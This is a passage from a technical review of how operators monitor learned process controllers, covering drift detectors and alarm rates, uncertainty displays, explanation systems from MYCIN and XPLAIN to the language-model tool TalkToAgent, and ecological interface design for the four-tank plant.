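$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+A_t-\bar A\big)$$

The detector's score at time $t$ is $A_t$, and its average in normal running is $\bar A$. If the average is 1.0 and the alarm threshold is 10, a steady score of 1.2 raises the alarm after about 50 checks, although a single score of 1.2 would not look alarming.

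Experiments in small simulations show how much a detector can miss when it judges one step at a time. Researchers trained controllers on tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, with random noise. They then made each noise value depend on earlier ones while keeping the noise the same size. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates an abnormal step higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In the simplest simulation, a leading detector based on one-step prediction errors averaged 0.51. The researchers' own detector, DEXTER, which looks for patterns in the last ten steps, scored 0.89 and 0.83 on the two kinds of dependence tested.

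DEXTER was slower than the prediction-error detector when the researchers severely altered the effect of the controller's actions on the cart. With a CUSUM added to each, the prediction-error detector raised the alarm after 1.7 steps on average, and DEXTER took 50. For a minor version of the same change, DEXTER was faster, taking 45 steps to the other detector's 153. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two. Aljaafari and colleagues report that DEXTER's 794 features per reading are unnecessary. Their detector uses only the average over a short window and the latest value's similarity to the rest of the window. They report that it is about 5 percentage points more accurate on average, with about one six-hundredth of the computing.

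The benchmarks simulate carts, pendulums and robot arms, but they include faults familiar to plant engineers, such as sensor drift, sensor shutdown and bad calibration. None of these detector studies tested operators, and there appears to be no published test of such a detector for a learned controller with process operators, even on a plant simulator. The closest process study, *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), took a different approach. It built a PID controller into the policy of a simulated stirred-tank reactor, and this policy followed setpoint paths outside its training range better than an ordinary learned policy did. That may make a warning less urgent, but the design doesn't alert operators when the controller is outside its training range.

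### How many warnings are true

Suppose a detector checks the plant every minute, gives a false warning in 1% of normal minutes, and detects 90% of abnormal ones. In 30 days, the plant has one 60-minute excursion.

| | Minutes | Warning minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 43,140 | 431 |
| Real excursion | 60 | 54 |
| Total | 43,200 | 485 |

Only 54 of the 485 warning minutes, or about 11%, are true. The share is low because normal minutes outnumber abnormal ones by 719 to 1, not because the detector is especially bad. To make half the warning minutes true, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 800 normal minutes. The operator now gets about 14 false warnings a day, in addition to ordinary alarms, which industry guidance already recommends limiting to a maximum rate.

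Grouping joins nearby warnings into one alarm, so the 54 true warnings become a single alarm. If the false warnings are scattered at random, merging those up to ten minutes apart still leaves about 390 false alarms. The operator has fewer alarms to acknowledge, but only about one in 390 is real. If the false warnings instead come in half-hour bursts, for example during changes of product grade, grouping leaves about 14 false alarms and one true one.

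A delay, such as requiring three warnings in a row, has the opposite strengths. When false warnings are scattered, it reduces false alarms to about one every two years, and the real excursion still triggers an alarm after about four minutes on average. When false warnings come in half-hour bursts, it barely reduces false alarms. Engineers therefore need to record how long false warnings last before choosing either remedy. They should also check whether the 90% refers to whole excursions or to minutes within them, because missing one excursion in ten completely is much worse than missing a few minutes of each.

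Published false-alarm rates need careful interpretation. Nasvytis and colleagues set theirs at 1% per episode, and an episode in their simulations lasts about 200 steps. If a detector checked every minute and reset after every 200 checks, that rate would produce about two false alarms a month. Without the resets there would be more, because random variation alone eventually carries a cumulative sum over any threshold. Engineers usually subtract slightly more than the average score at each step to slow this down.

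### Responses to unreliable warnings

In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) tested what people do when few alarms are true. In a simplified simulation of control-room work in a chemical plant, 56 participants ordered chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of finished product. The participants couldn't verify an alarm. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. At 70% and 90%, people responded to more than nine alarms in ten. At lower levels, they responded to roughly the share of alarms they believed to be true, so the 10% group responded least.

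Operators would probably ignore the 11% detector too, and that could be reasonable. The experiment penalized a needless response as heavily as a missed fault, so ignoring a 10% alarm was the better choice. With eight false warnings for every true one, responding is worthwhile only if missing a real excursion does more than about eight times as much harm as a needless response. That is easily true if the response is a glance at a trend chart, but may not be if it is a takeover. Operators can also check some warnings against other instruments, which the participants couldn't do. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, note findings that information for checking an alarm counters the habit of ignoring alarms. A warning that names the unfamiliar reading, or shows the prediction beside the measurement, would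 give operators some of that information.

Warnings can also be graded. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared systems with two, three and four levels in the same kind of simulation with 44 students. Each system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers.

| System | Responses to each kind of alert |
|---|---|
| Two levels | 38 of 68 red |
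| Three levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow |
| Four levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow |

People made the fewest wrong decisions with four warning levels and the most with two, because they made fewer needless repairs rather than because they missed fewer faults. They almost entirely ignored the 34 yellow warnings in the four-level system, although 18% of these, about six, indicated real faults. The researchers suspect that participants treated yellow as green, in which case a two-level system with a higher threshold might have done as well. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found no benefit of three levels over two in an aviation experiment with student pilots. Missing an unfamiliar state may matter far more than checking needlessly, so grading these warnings seems useful mainly for saving operators' attention.

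### A number, a band, a map or an alarm

A confidence figure is compact but doesn't specify what the controller is confident about. For their master's thesis, *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, supervised partly at ABB, Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) showed four participants at a Swedish paper mill a prototype that forecast pulp brightness with 42% confidence. Most took this as the chance that the forecast would match the outcome. For a continuous quantity, that means little unless the screen shows how close counts as a match. One participant said the number wasn't very informative without context, and participants wanted to know whether the uncertainty came from limited data, seasonal raw material or poor calibration. Those causes call for different responses, as noise and drift do in the tanks.

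The prototype also drew a blurred band around the forecast. Several participants found it intuitive, but one couldn't tell what the colors meant. Because the band is in plant units, an operator can see whether it reaches a limit. But a band calculated from familiar data may stay narrow in an unfamiliar state, so the display should remove it or mark it as invalid when the detector fires.

Participants rated the display between 0.67 and 1.0 on scales from −2 to +2, although one of the four was negative throughout. They especially liked seeing how accurate past forecasts had been. But in earlier interviews, an operator objected that conditions always change and that a record of past accuracy would give "a false sense of security". This objection is strongest for unfamiliar states. The thesis measured opinions and acceptance, not whether operators made better decisions.

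Performance data come from less similar work. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people online to match customer emails with prepared replies ranked by an AI. One group saw a decimal score for each reply and the other saw a traffic light. In two of the ten cases, the AI ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second.

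| Scores of first and second choice | Lights | Correct with decimals | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow, red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow, yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

People who saw the lights did worse when the right answer was marked red and better when both answers were marked yellow, which may have prompted them to judge for themselves. Reported workload did not differ significantly. The groups also differed on one case where the AI was right, a difference the researchers couldn't explain, and the emails varied in difficulty. The results still suggest that how well a color display works depends heavily on where its designers set the thresholds.

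None of these experiments tested a map of familiar operating regions. Such a map could plot level 1 against level 2, shade the area that training covered, and show the plant's recent path. It would suit the slow drift of an optimizer, because the operator could see the path approaching the edge of the shaded area weeks before any alarm. But a flat map shows only two quantities. With the drifted valve, the plant would still appear in the middle of the shaded area, so the map needs a prediction-error signal beside it.

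An alarm is the only one of these displays that works when the operator isn't looking. It is suitable when the operator needs to act at once, for example by stopping setpoint changes or preparing to take over. When the controller has merely entered a region with little training data, a marked band or a position on a map gives the operator the same information without interrupting them.

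## Explanations in words, from expert systems to language models

Forecast curves, lists of limits, attribution bars and warnings show different information, so an operator has to know which display to open. With explanations in words, the operator could ask a question instead. Expert systems offered this from the 1970s. They reached conclusions by applying if-then rules taken from human specialists, and some could list the rules they had applied. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, can now answer questions about controllers too, but they generate their answers outside the controller.

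### "Why" and "how"

The best-known early example is MYCIN, a program that diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions. When MYCIN asked for a fact about the patient, the physician could type "why" instead of answering.

Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, prints a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user's first "why" displays the rule that needs the answer, by which a patient who isn't a compromised host isn't immunosuppressed. The second displays the next rule, by which a patient who isn't immunosuppressed hasn't received steroids. The third shows that steroids, in a patient with bacterial meningitis,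 count as evidence for three particular kinds of bacteria. Each "why" moves one step closer to the program's goal of identifying the organism. After the session, the physician could ask "how" to trace a conclusion back to the rule and the answer that led to it.

These explanations come from a trace, the program's record of the rules it used. They are almost guaranteed to be faithful, because they describe the same steps that produced the conclusion.

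Suppose an expert system ran the four-tank plant with the rule "if level 1 is low and level 2 is at its setpoint, slow pump 1 and speed up pump 2". An operator who asked why pump 1 had slowed down would learn that level 1 was low and level 2 was at its setpoint. This explanation would be true, but most operators would still think the rule was a mistake.

### Why a trace is not a justification

When Clancey tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, he discovered that the reasons behind the rules were missing. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN did not contain this explanation because it could apply the rule without it. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

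A person who knows the reason for a rule can also tell when the rule stops applying. Clancey notes that experts break rules in unusual cases because they can reason about the justification. The tank rule is justified because most of pump 2's flow goes to the upper tank that drains into lower tank 1. If someone resets the valves so that most of each pump's flow goes straight down, the rule becomes wrong, but the trace would still correctly show that the controller had applied it. An operator would need to know about the piping to see the problem.

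Some steps in a trace have no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because one rule was number 535 and the other 543. Another rule screened out children by checking that the patient was over 17 before it considered alcoholism, but the trace listed this check beside the medical evidence.

Swartout found similar clutter in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. When a patient had a thyroid condition that increases sensitivity to the drug, the program reported that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. A physician had to infer from this that the program would lower the dose.

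Asking the specialists for the missing reasons didn't always help. Clancey reports that physicians often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons only slowly and tentatively. Some of the reasons people remember are false. Medical students learned to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to a bacterial infection by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited that account, but it still leads students to the right conclusion. In a plant, a false reason like this would do no harm until conditions changed and the true reason called for a different action.

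One could explain the chemistry behind the tetracycline rule in almost endless detail, but Clancey argues that people are satisfied once an explanation connects to something they already understand. He wrote a program that restated the data in 40 of MYCIN's meningitis rules as steps in a familiar story: organisms enter the body, travel to the site of infection, multiply and cause symptoms. For a plant operator, the familiar story is usually about where material and heat come from and where they go, so an explanation like "Pump 2 supplies most of tank 1's water" would probably be enough.

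### Recording the reasons in advance

Swartout solved this by recording the reasons while the program was being written. His system, XPLAIN, used an automatic programmer, a program that writes other programs. The automatic programmer took facts from a domain model, such as that low potassium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. It also used methods called domain principles, such as giving less of a drug to a patient whose condition worsens its harmful effects.

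The automatic programmer broke the goal of administering digitalis into smaller steps. To anticipate poisoning, it searched the facts for conditions that fitted the principle and found low potassium and high calcium. It then wrote a check for each and recorded how it had derived them. A physician who typed "why" when the program asked for the potassium level would learn that low potassium and digitalis can both lead to the dangerous rhythm, so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low. If the physician asked again about calcium, the program gave a shorter answer and pointed out the similarity to potassium.

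Swartout also collected some evidence on what people want to know. In 1979, medical students and fellows tried an older version of the digitalis program and asked their questions aloud. He did no formal analysis, but the questions fell into three groups: how the program calculated something, why its action was sensible, and what its own questions meant. One person wasn't sure whether "stable" kidney function could be abnormal but steady. XPLAIN could answer questions about methods and reasons, but not about the meaning of its words. An operator could have the same trouble with a label such as "level 1 error", which might mean a faulty reading or the distance from the setpoint.

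XPLAIN's justifications could only be as good as the facts and principles it started from. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) later described rule explanations in general more modestly, as design rationales supplied after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct.

A policy network has neither a rule trace nor a record like XPLAIN's, because training doesn't record the reason for each weight adjustment. The closest equivalents are the reward, which contains the goals, and the simulator, which contains the facts about the plant. Any explanation in words of why the policy slowed pump 1 must be put together afterwards from sources like these.

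### TalkToAgent

Kim and colleagues built TalkToAgent because plant specialists may not know which explanation method suits their question or how to interpret the result. The system uses five "agents", each a language model with its own instructions. All five run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by default.

- The coordinator reads the question, chooses an explanation tool and fills in its settings, such as the pump voltage and the time interval. If no tool fits, its instructions are to return an error.
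- The coder writes program code when a tool needs it, either to split the reward into parts or to create an alternative control rule.
- The evaluator checks whether the new code does what the user asked.
- The debugger suggests corrections when the code crashes or the evaluator rejects it.
- The explainer turns the resulting charts into a short text.

The tools are ordinary programs that calculate Shapley values, run the policy forward or simulate a different move. MYCIN always interpreted "why" as "which rule needs this answer?", whereas TalkToAgent has to choose among five interpretations.

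| Type of question | Example | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Important measurements | Which reading matters most to the controller now? | Shapley values |
| Expected outcome | What is the controller trying to achieve in the long run? | Rollout with the reward split into parts |
| A different move | Why not hold pump 1 at 2.5 volts for 200 seconds? | Simulation with fixed voltages |
| A different style | Why not control more conservatively? | Simulation with altered moves |
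| A different policy | Why not use an on-off controller? | New code, then simulation |

To simulate a different style of control, the system has to turn a word such as "conservative" into a number. It uses a smoothing factor $\alpha$:

$$a^{\text{new}}_t=a^{\text{new}}_{t-1}+\alpha\left(a^{\text{prev}}_t-a^{\text{new}}_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $a^{\text{prev}}_t$ is the controller's original move at step $t$ and $a^{\text{new}}_t$ is the altered one. With $\alpha=1$, nothing changes. Values between 0 and 1 make the moves more gradual, and the coordinator uses them for words such as "conservative". Values above 1 exaggerate each change, for "aggressive". For "opposite" behaviour, a separate formula reflects the moves around the starting value:

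$$a^{\text{new}}_t=a^{\text{prev}}_0+\alpha\left(a^{\text{prev}}_t-a^{\text{prev}}_0\right)$$

with a negative $\alpha$. Suppose the controller cuts pump 1 from 3.0 to 2.8 volts and keeps it there.

| Step | Original | Conservative, $\alpha=0.3$ | Aggressive, $\alpha=1.5$ | Opposite, $\alpha=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.94 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 2.90 | 2.85 | 3.20 |
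| 3 | 2.80 | 2.87 | 2.78 | 3.20 |

The conservative version reaches the same voltage as the original, but more slowly. An operator who asks for conservative control may mean something else, such as staying further from the limits. Slower moves can bring the plant closer to a limit, for example if a drain opens too gradually to stop a tank overflowing. The word also covers very different speeds. Both 0.3 and 0.9 count as conservative, but after three steps 0.3 has completed about two-thirds of the change and 0.9 nearly all of it. The screen should therefore show the altered pump voltages as well as the word.

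### How well the system chose its tools

Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator on 90 questions they had produced themselves, with 20 of each type except the "different policy" type, which had 10. They tried four OpenAI models, each with and without worked examples in its instructions, and repeated the test ten times.

| Model | Correct with examples | Correct without examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 96.6% |
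| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 88.7% | 85.0% |

The best result was about two mistakes in 90 questions, and the worst was 13 or 14. Most mistakes involved questions about style, such as a request to keep the same action, which another tool could also have handled. GPT-4.1 filled in the tools' settings correctly every time. Newer models are now available and would probably do at least as well.

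An operator's questions may be harder than these. "Why is it doing that?" could be a request for the important measurements, the expected outcome or a comparison with another move. If the coordinator chooses the wrong meaning, the operator gets a correct answer to a different question, which is harder to notice than an error message. One remedy is to print the interpreted question above the answer, for example "Pump 1 held at 3.0 volts from 14:10 to 14:13, compared with the controller's own moves".

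The second test covered the only counterfactual questions that need new code. The system had to write control rules for ten questions, with up to ten attempts at each, and the researchers repeated the test seven times with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The debugger reduced the number of both attempts and failures. Without it, the system often repeated the same error. The coder's instructions allow only simple rules, so the system should refuse a request to compare the policy with a PID controller or MPC, the alternatives a plant is most likely to have.

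In this test, code counted as successful if it ran and the evaluator accepted it. The evaluator is also a language model, and it can wrongly accept or reject code. Kim and colleagues list a case in which it rejected a rule because pump 2 had not gone to 1.5 volts when level 4 was above 0.7. Their settings give that level a maximum of 0.6, so the condition may never have arisen. Ordinary code could check rules this simple more reliably by counting the simulated steps where the condition held but the pump voltage was wrong.

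Finally, Kim and colleagues judged a few complete answers themselves and found them accurate and intuitive. They report no study with operators.

### Errors added by narration

The sample answers show that an explanation can be wrong even when the calculation behind it is right. When asked which reading mattered most, the system answered that the distance of level 2 from its setpoint had the largest effect on pump 1. It added that the controller was therefore adjusting pump 1 mainly to correct tank 2. The Shapley value supports the first statement, but it doesn't show the purpose of the adjustment.

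This inference can easily fail. After level 1's setpoint rises, the attribution for slowing pump 1 goes entirely to level 1, so by the same reasoning the explanation would be that the controller is slowing pump 1 to correct tank 1. The controller is actually slowing pump 1 to keep tank 2 steady while pump 2 speeds up.

Another sample answer covers the test in which Kim and colleagues reversed the controller's moves. They found that this eased the dip in level 1 but worsened level 2 and overall control. According to the system's answer, however, the opposite moves amplify the inverse response and destabilize both levels. The answer is right that the controller's moves were better overall, but an operator who only needed to protect tank 1 for three minutes would not learn from it that the opposite moves could do so. The wording varies between runs, so another run might have mentioned this.

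A written explanation can also give a cause that nobody has tested. The on-off controller left level 1 too low and level 2 too high, and the explanation given was that the pumps switched aggressively between 1 and 8 volts. Another cause would fit the same curves. Suppose the rule runs each pump at 8 volts when its own lower tank is low and at 1 volt otherwise, and that 30% of each pump's flow goes directly into that tank. If level 1 is low and level 2 is high, pump 1 runs at 8 volts and pump 2 at 1. Once the upper tanks have settled, tank 2 receives nearly twice as much water as tank 1, although tank 1 is the one that is low. This could happen without any switching. An engineer who believed the explanation might try a gentler on-off rule, when the better solution would be to swap the pumps in the rule.

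MYCIN's traces could be unhelpful, but they listed only rules the program had used. The explainer in TalkToAgent has no such restriction. It is instructed to use a written description of the plant to relate the results to how the plant's inputs affect its outputs. This makes the text more useful to a specialist than a list of numbers, but it also lets the model write a convincing paragraph about the tanks even when the chart doesn't support it.

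The written plant description creates a maintenance problem that Swartout had already seen with canned text, the prepared sentences that programmers used to attach to parts of a program. Programmers could change the program without changing the text, so the two tended to stop matching. If pump 2's valve drifts from 30% to 40% and nobody updates the plant description, the language model will keep basing its explanations on the old value.

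Errors in a tool can pass into the explanation in the same way. Kim and colleagues corrected a mistake in their Shapley calculation after making one of their figures, and the numbers and text changed slightly. They report that their main conclusions still hold. But the explainer had also written a fluent account of the uncorrected result, so an operator cannot tell from fluency that a calculation is faulty.

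### Explaining or remembering

A language model may also describe what usually happens in a system of that kind instead of what the data show. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, tested this with two simple games common in reinforcement-learning research. In one, a player crosses a frozen lake with holes in it, and in the other, a spacecraft has to land between two markers. The researchers collected 91 failures by trained players and asked GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 to explain each one.

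For the 44 failed landings, they also hid the identity of the game by removing its name and reversing the order of the readings, while keeping the underlying motion the same. A model that bases its explanations on the data should do about as well as before. Explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 scored the same or higher for qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness, but lower for correctness. DeepSeek-R1 improved on every measure.

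The researchers think this pattern is consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relying partly on memorized information about the game. The pattern could also have arisen because the game's name helps a model interpret the readings, so removing it takes away useful information as well as a source of bias. The differences were modest, and the researchers doubt that they fully disguised the game.

GPT-5 scored all the models' explanations, including its own. It judged correctness by comparing each explanation with one prepared by a person, and one of the researchers reviewed all the judgements and found them mostly reliable. Any bias in the scores probably affects the comparison between the original and disguised games less than it affects the ranking of the three models.

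Helpfulness went up while correctness went down, which is worrying for a control room. An operator can see immediately whether an answer is short and clear, but usually can't check whether it is correct. The four-tank plant is a standard teaching example, so a language model's training data probably included many descriptions of it. Those descriptions wouldn't help with a plant whose valves someone had reset, or with a column whose piping differs from the textbook.

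Adding the game's full documentation to the question lowered the overall scores of the models' explanations, mainly because they became longer and followed the instructions less closely. Correctness changed little, improving only for Llama 3.2, the smallest model. Adding a plant's manuals to every question may therefore be less useful than it sounds.

### Safeguards

The most effective safeguard is probably to let the language model choose the calculation but not perform it. TalkToAgent already works this way. Kim and colleagues point out that its tools give the same results every time, though the text varies. The operator can then check the text against the chart if both are on the screen. Yin and colleagues similarly use a language model to turn their fuzzy rules into reports, so the rules remain available for comparison.

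Automation suppliers use the name "copilot" for language-model assistants that may do different jobs. Finding a start-up procedure in a manual or summarizing the last hour's alarms doesn't explain a controller. An assistant that answers questions about a controller might run a simulation or write a likely reason after reading the trends, and the two answers could look identical on screen. Plant managers considering a copilot should ask which program produced each number and each stated cause.

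Engineers can limit the text further by using sentence templates for the results, such as "Level 1 reaches its lowest point, 3 mm below its present value, in 1 minute". The software fills in the numbers, so the language model can't change them. Templates are less flexible than free text, but they avoid the main weakness of canned text because their content comes from the current calculation.

Causal statements need a separate check. XPLAIN could state that low potassium was dangerous, since someone had entered that link into its model. A control-room system could likewise allow a causal statement only if it matches a link in an engineer-reviewed map of the plant. The system should also label each statement as a fact about the plant or about the controller. For example, "Pump 2 supplies most of tank 1's water" is a fact about the plant, because it would be true whatever the policy network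 had computed.

Before operators see the system, engineers can test whether its text depends on the results it describes. They can, for example, reverse the sign of an attribution, swap the curves for levels 1 and 2, or supply a chart from a plant with a drifted valve. If the text still gives the usual explanation, the model is writing from memory or from the plant description. Researchers test attributions in a similar way, by randomizing a network's weights and checking that the attribution changes.

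There is little evidence that any of this works. Kim and colleagues showed that the debugger helps the system produce code that runs and satisfies the evaluator. Neither they nor Suntharamoorthy and colleagues tested the fixed sentences, the reviewed cause maps or the labelled causes, or measured whether a reader could spot a wrong explanation.

Written answers also take time. Kim and colleagues capped theirs at 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, to avoid distracting users with too much information. Reading that much takes more than half a minute, and the four-tank controller makes a new move every 20 seconds. The controller would make several moves while an operator typed a question, waited for the simulation and read the answer. That delay is acceptable for an operator curious about a slow change on a quiet shift, or for an engineer reviewing an event the next day. During an upset, a curve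 already on the screen would be much quicker to use.

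## Showing the controller within a picture of the plant

The displays described so far explain the controller. After taking over, the operator has to run the plant without the controller, and the reason for its last move may no longer matter. Displays based on ecological interface design (EID) instead show what the plant can and cannot do at the moment, whether a person, a PID controller or a neural network is moving the valves.

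### From readings to the state of the plant

Operators can't directly observe much of what they need to know, such as whether water is being lost or where heat is going. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, criticize the traditional control-room design, in which every sensor has its own meter or number. They compare it to a ruler, which a person can use to find the area of a triangle only by knowing the formula and doing the calculation.

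They also imagine tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms. The person can't see the shoe and has to read 15 meters, which give the positions of both laces, both arms and the shoe. The task would be difficult even if everything worked, and a broken lace would be hard to notice.

In normal running, operators can in principle work out the state of the process from individual readings, though this takes knowledge and effort, but during a fault they generally can't. Ecological interface design (EID) therefore aims to present the state of the process in a form that people can take in at a glance, and to support slower reasoning when a glance isn't enough.

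### The four-tank plant at five levels

To decide what to show, designers use Rasmussen's means-end hierarchy, also called the abstraction hierarchy. It describes the same plant at several levels, usually five. For any item at one level, the level above shows why it is there, and the level below shows how it works.

| Level | In the four-tank plant |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Hold levels 1 and 2 at their setpoints without overflowing any tank |
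| Physical laws | Water that enters a tank either leaves it or raises its level |
| General functions | Pumping, splitting, storing and draining |
| Equipment | Two pumps with a maximum of 8 volts, two valves that split the flow, four tanks with outlets |
| Appearance and location | Where the pumps stand and how the pipes run |

An ordinary process graphic shows mostly equipment. An ecological display also shows the levels above the equipment, including the physical laws. These laws are especially useful because they hold during every fault, including ones no designer foresaw.

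In the drifted-valve example, 40% of pump 2's flow goes straight down instead of 30%. The controller has compensated, so pump 1 delivers 6.7 millilitres per second and pump 2 delivers 13.3. Both lower levels are at their setpoints, so the readings operators watch most closely look normal. A mass-balance display would calculate each tank's outflow from its level, and its inflow from the pump speeds, the upper tanks' levels and the old 30% split.

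| Tank | Calculated inflow | Calculated outflow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper tank fed by pump 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Upper tank fed by pump 2 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 1.3 missing |
| Lower tank 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Lower tank 2 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 1.3 extra |

The water missing from the upper tank has gone to another tank, which points to a fault in the valve on pump 2, the only part that feeds both. A leak from the upper tank would leave water missing there but no extra water elsewhere. If the upper tank's transmitter read too low, the display would show water missing from that tank and extra water in lower tank 1, which it drains into. Prediction error alone wouldn't distinguish these three faults.

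The display needs accurate outlet sizes and reliable level readings. While the levels are changing, it also has to account for the water that each tank is storing or releasing, or every manoeuvre would look like a leak.

### Evidence from simulators

Much of the laboratory work on EID used DURESS, a simulated process in which people control water and heat in two reservoirs. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month study of a later version, DURESS II. One group used an ecological display and the other a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Both groups started up, adjusted and shut down the process, and dealt with routine and unusual faults. People with the ecological display generally detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner, although individuals differed substantially.

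*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* reports an earlier DURESS experiment in which novices and experts in the physics watched normal, faulty and random events, then had to diagnose what had happened and recall the state of the system. Researchers could use the same test for a learned controller's display, because it measures what people know about the plant.

Results from a small simulated process may not carry over to a large plant. Jamieson and Skraaning make this argument about automation research in general in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They hold that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that models built on laboratory tasks have poorly predicted operators' performance in the two researchers' own realistic simulator studies.

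In *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, Jamieson (2007) tested ecological displays with professional operators on an industrial simulator. One group used the plant's existing displays, another used an ecological display based only on an analysis of the process, and a third used an ecological display that also included information about the operators' tasks. Operators with either ecological display finished the trials more quickly and made fewer control actions than those with the existing displays. Only the version with task information was reported to improve fault diagnosis and overall performance scores, so a display that shows the process may also need to give operators some guidance on what to do.

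The most realistic evidence comes from a full-scale simulator of a boiling-water nuclear reactor. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested six licensed crews. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results describe the six people who operated that side. After about seven hours of training, each crew worked through six scenarios, using three kinds of display in turn:

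- computer versions of the plant's original wall panels
- an improved version of these with small trend charts and some new graphics
- ecological displays, with the original ones for the rest of the plant

Plant procedures covered the disturbances in three of the six scenarios. Each scenario had a detection phase of 5 to 10 minutes, ending just before the first alarm, and a mitigation phase of 30 to 40 minutes. A process expert scored the operators' actions against solutions prepared beforehand, and the researchers adjusted the scores statistically for workload.

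| | Before the first alarm | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures cover the event | Little difference between displays | Little difference |
| Procedures don't cover the event | Ecological displays clearly better | Little difference |

Averaged over all conditions, display type made no significant difference (p = 0.41). The pattern in the table was significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores, but it rests on few observations, since each crew used each display in only one scenario of each type.

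Lau and colleagues had expected the benefit to continue after the alarm. They suggest two reasons why it didn't. Operators may have been carrying out a plan by then rather than solving a problem, and the ecological displays used the same controls as the original ones. The displays helped operators notice an unfamiliar event early, which might give them more time to prepare for a takeover, but there was no sign that they helped operators handle the event.

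Results on situation awareness, the operator's knowledge of the plant's state and how it is likely to change, also depended on the scenario. Burns, Jamieson and colleagues (2007), in *Supporting situation awareness through ecological interface design*, found that ecological displays gave operators better situation awareness in events the plant wasn't designed for, where they couldn't rely on procedures. They found no advantage where procedures were available, and recommended adding task-based displays for that kind of work.

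In a master's thesis on the same displays, *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, however, Kwok (2007) concluded that operators' awareness was similar with ecological and traditional displays. The two conclusions are compatible if the benefit was limited to some scenarios. Kwok expected operators to benefit more with training and experience, since the ecological displays were new to them.

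### Where the controller belongs

These experiments tested pictures of the process rather than ways of showing an automatic controller. *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis* points out that earlier work domain analyses had not explored how to represent automated components, even though operators' problems with automation are well documented. Designers have at least three options for showing the controller.

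The simplest way to show the controller is to draw it as another component, with its own purpose and limits. This works well for a PID controller, which connects one measurement to one valve and can sit between them on the diagram. A learned controller is harder to place because it connects to so much of the diagram. At Kawasaki, a box with a line to each of the 930 sensors would show almost nothing.

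In the four-tank plant, designers could split the controller into one symbol per pump, but that would suggest that each pump's speed is decided separately, when the policy chooses both together. Jamieson and Skraaning faced a similar question while planning highly automated nuclear plants. They had to consider whether operators should deal with many automatic agents, each responsible for a component or subsystem, or with a single agent above them all. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels of automation.

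Another option is to give the automation its own hierarchy. The paper on representing automation does this for a camera, describing the automation's purposes, functions and the components it uses for control. It argues that operators need this information and that an analysis of control tasks alone would normally miss it. For the learned controller, the top level would hold the objectives in its reward, and the equipment level the transmitters, the policy network and any safety filter. This hierarchy would help when the plant is working normally but a transmitter that feeds the policy has failed.

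The level of physical laws is hard to carry over to the controller, though. In the plant's hierarchy, conservation of mass connects the pumps to the plant's purpose, but no such law connects a policy network's weights to its objectives. The designer would have to leave the level empty or fill it with an attribution or a surrogate, which may not represent the network faithfully. A second hierarchy also gives the operator another structure to learn and compare with the plant.

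The remaining option is to mark the controller's activity on a single picture of the plant. The thesis *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis* provides a basis for this. It separates the automation from the process being controlled, then proposes that the operator and the automation use the same representation of the limits that the process places on control. Designers could apply this to a process screen by marking the controller's target and the range that the equipment allows it to achieve.

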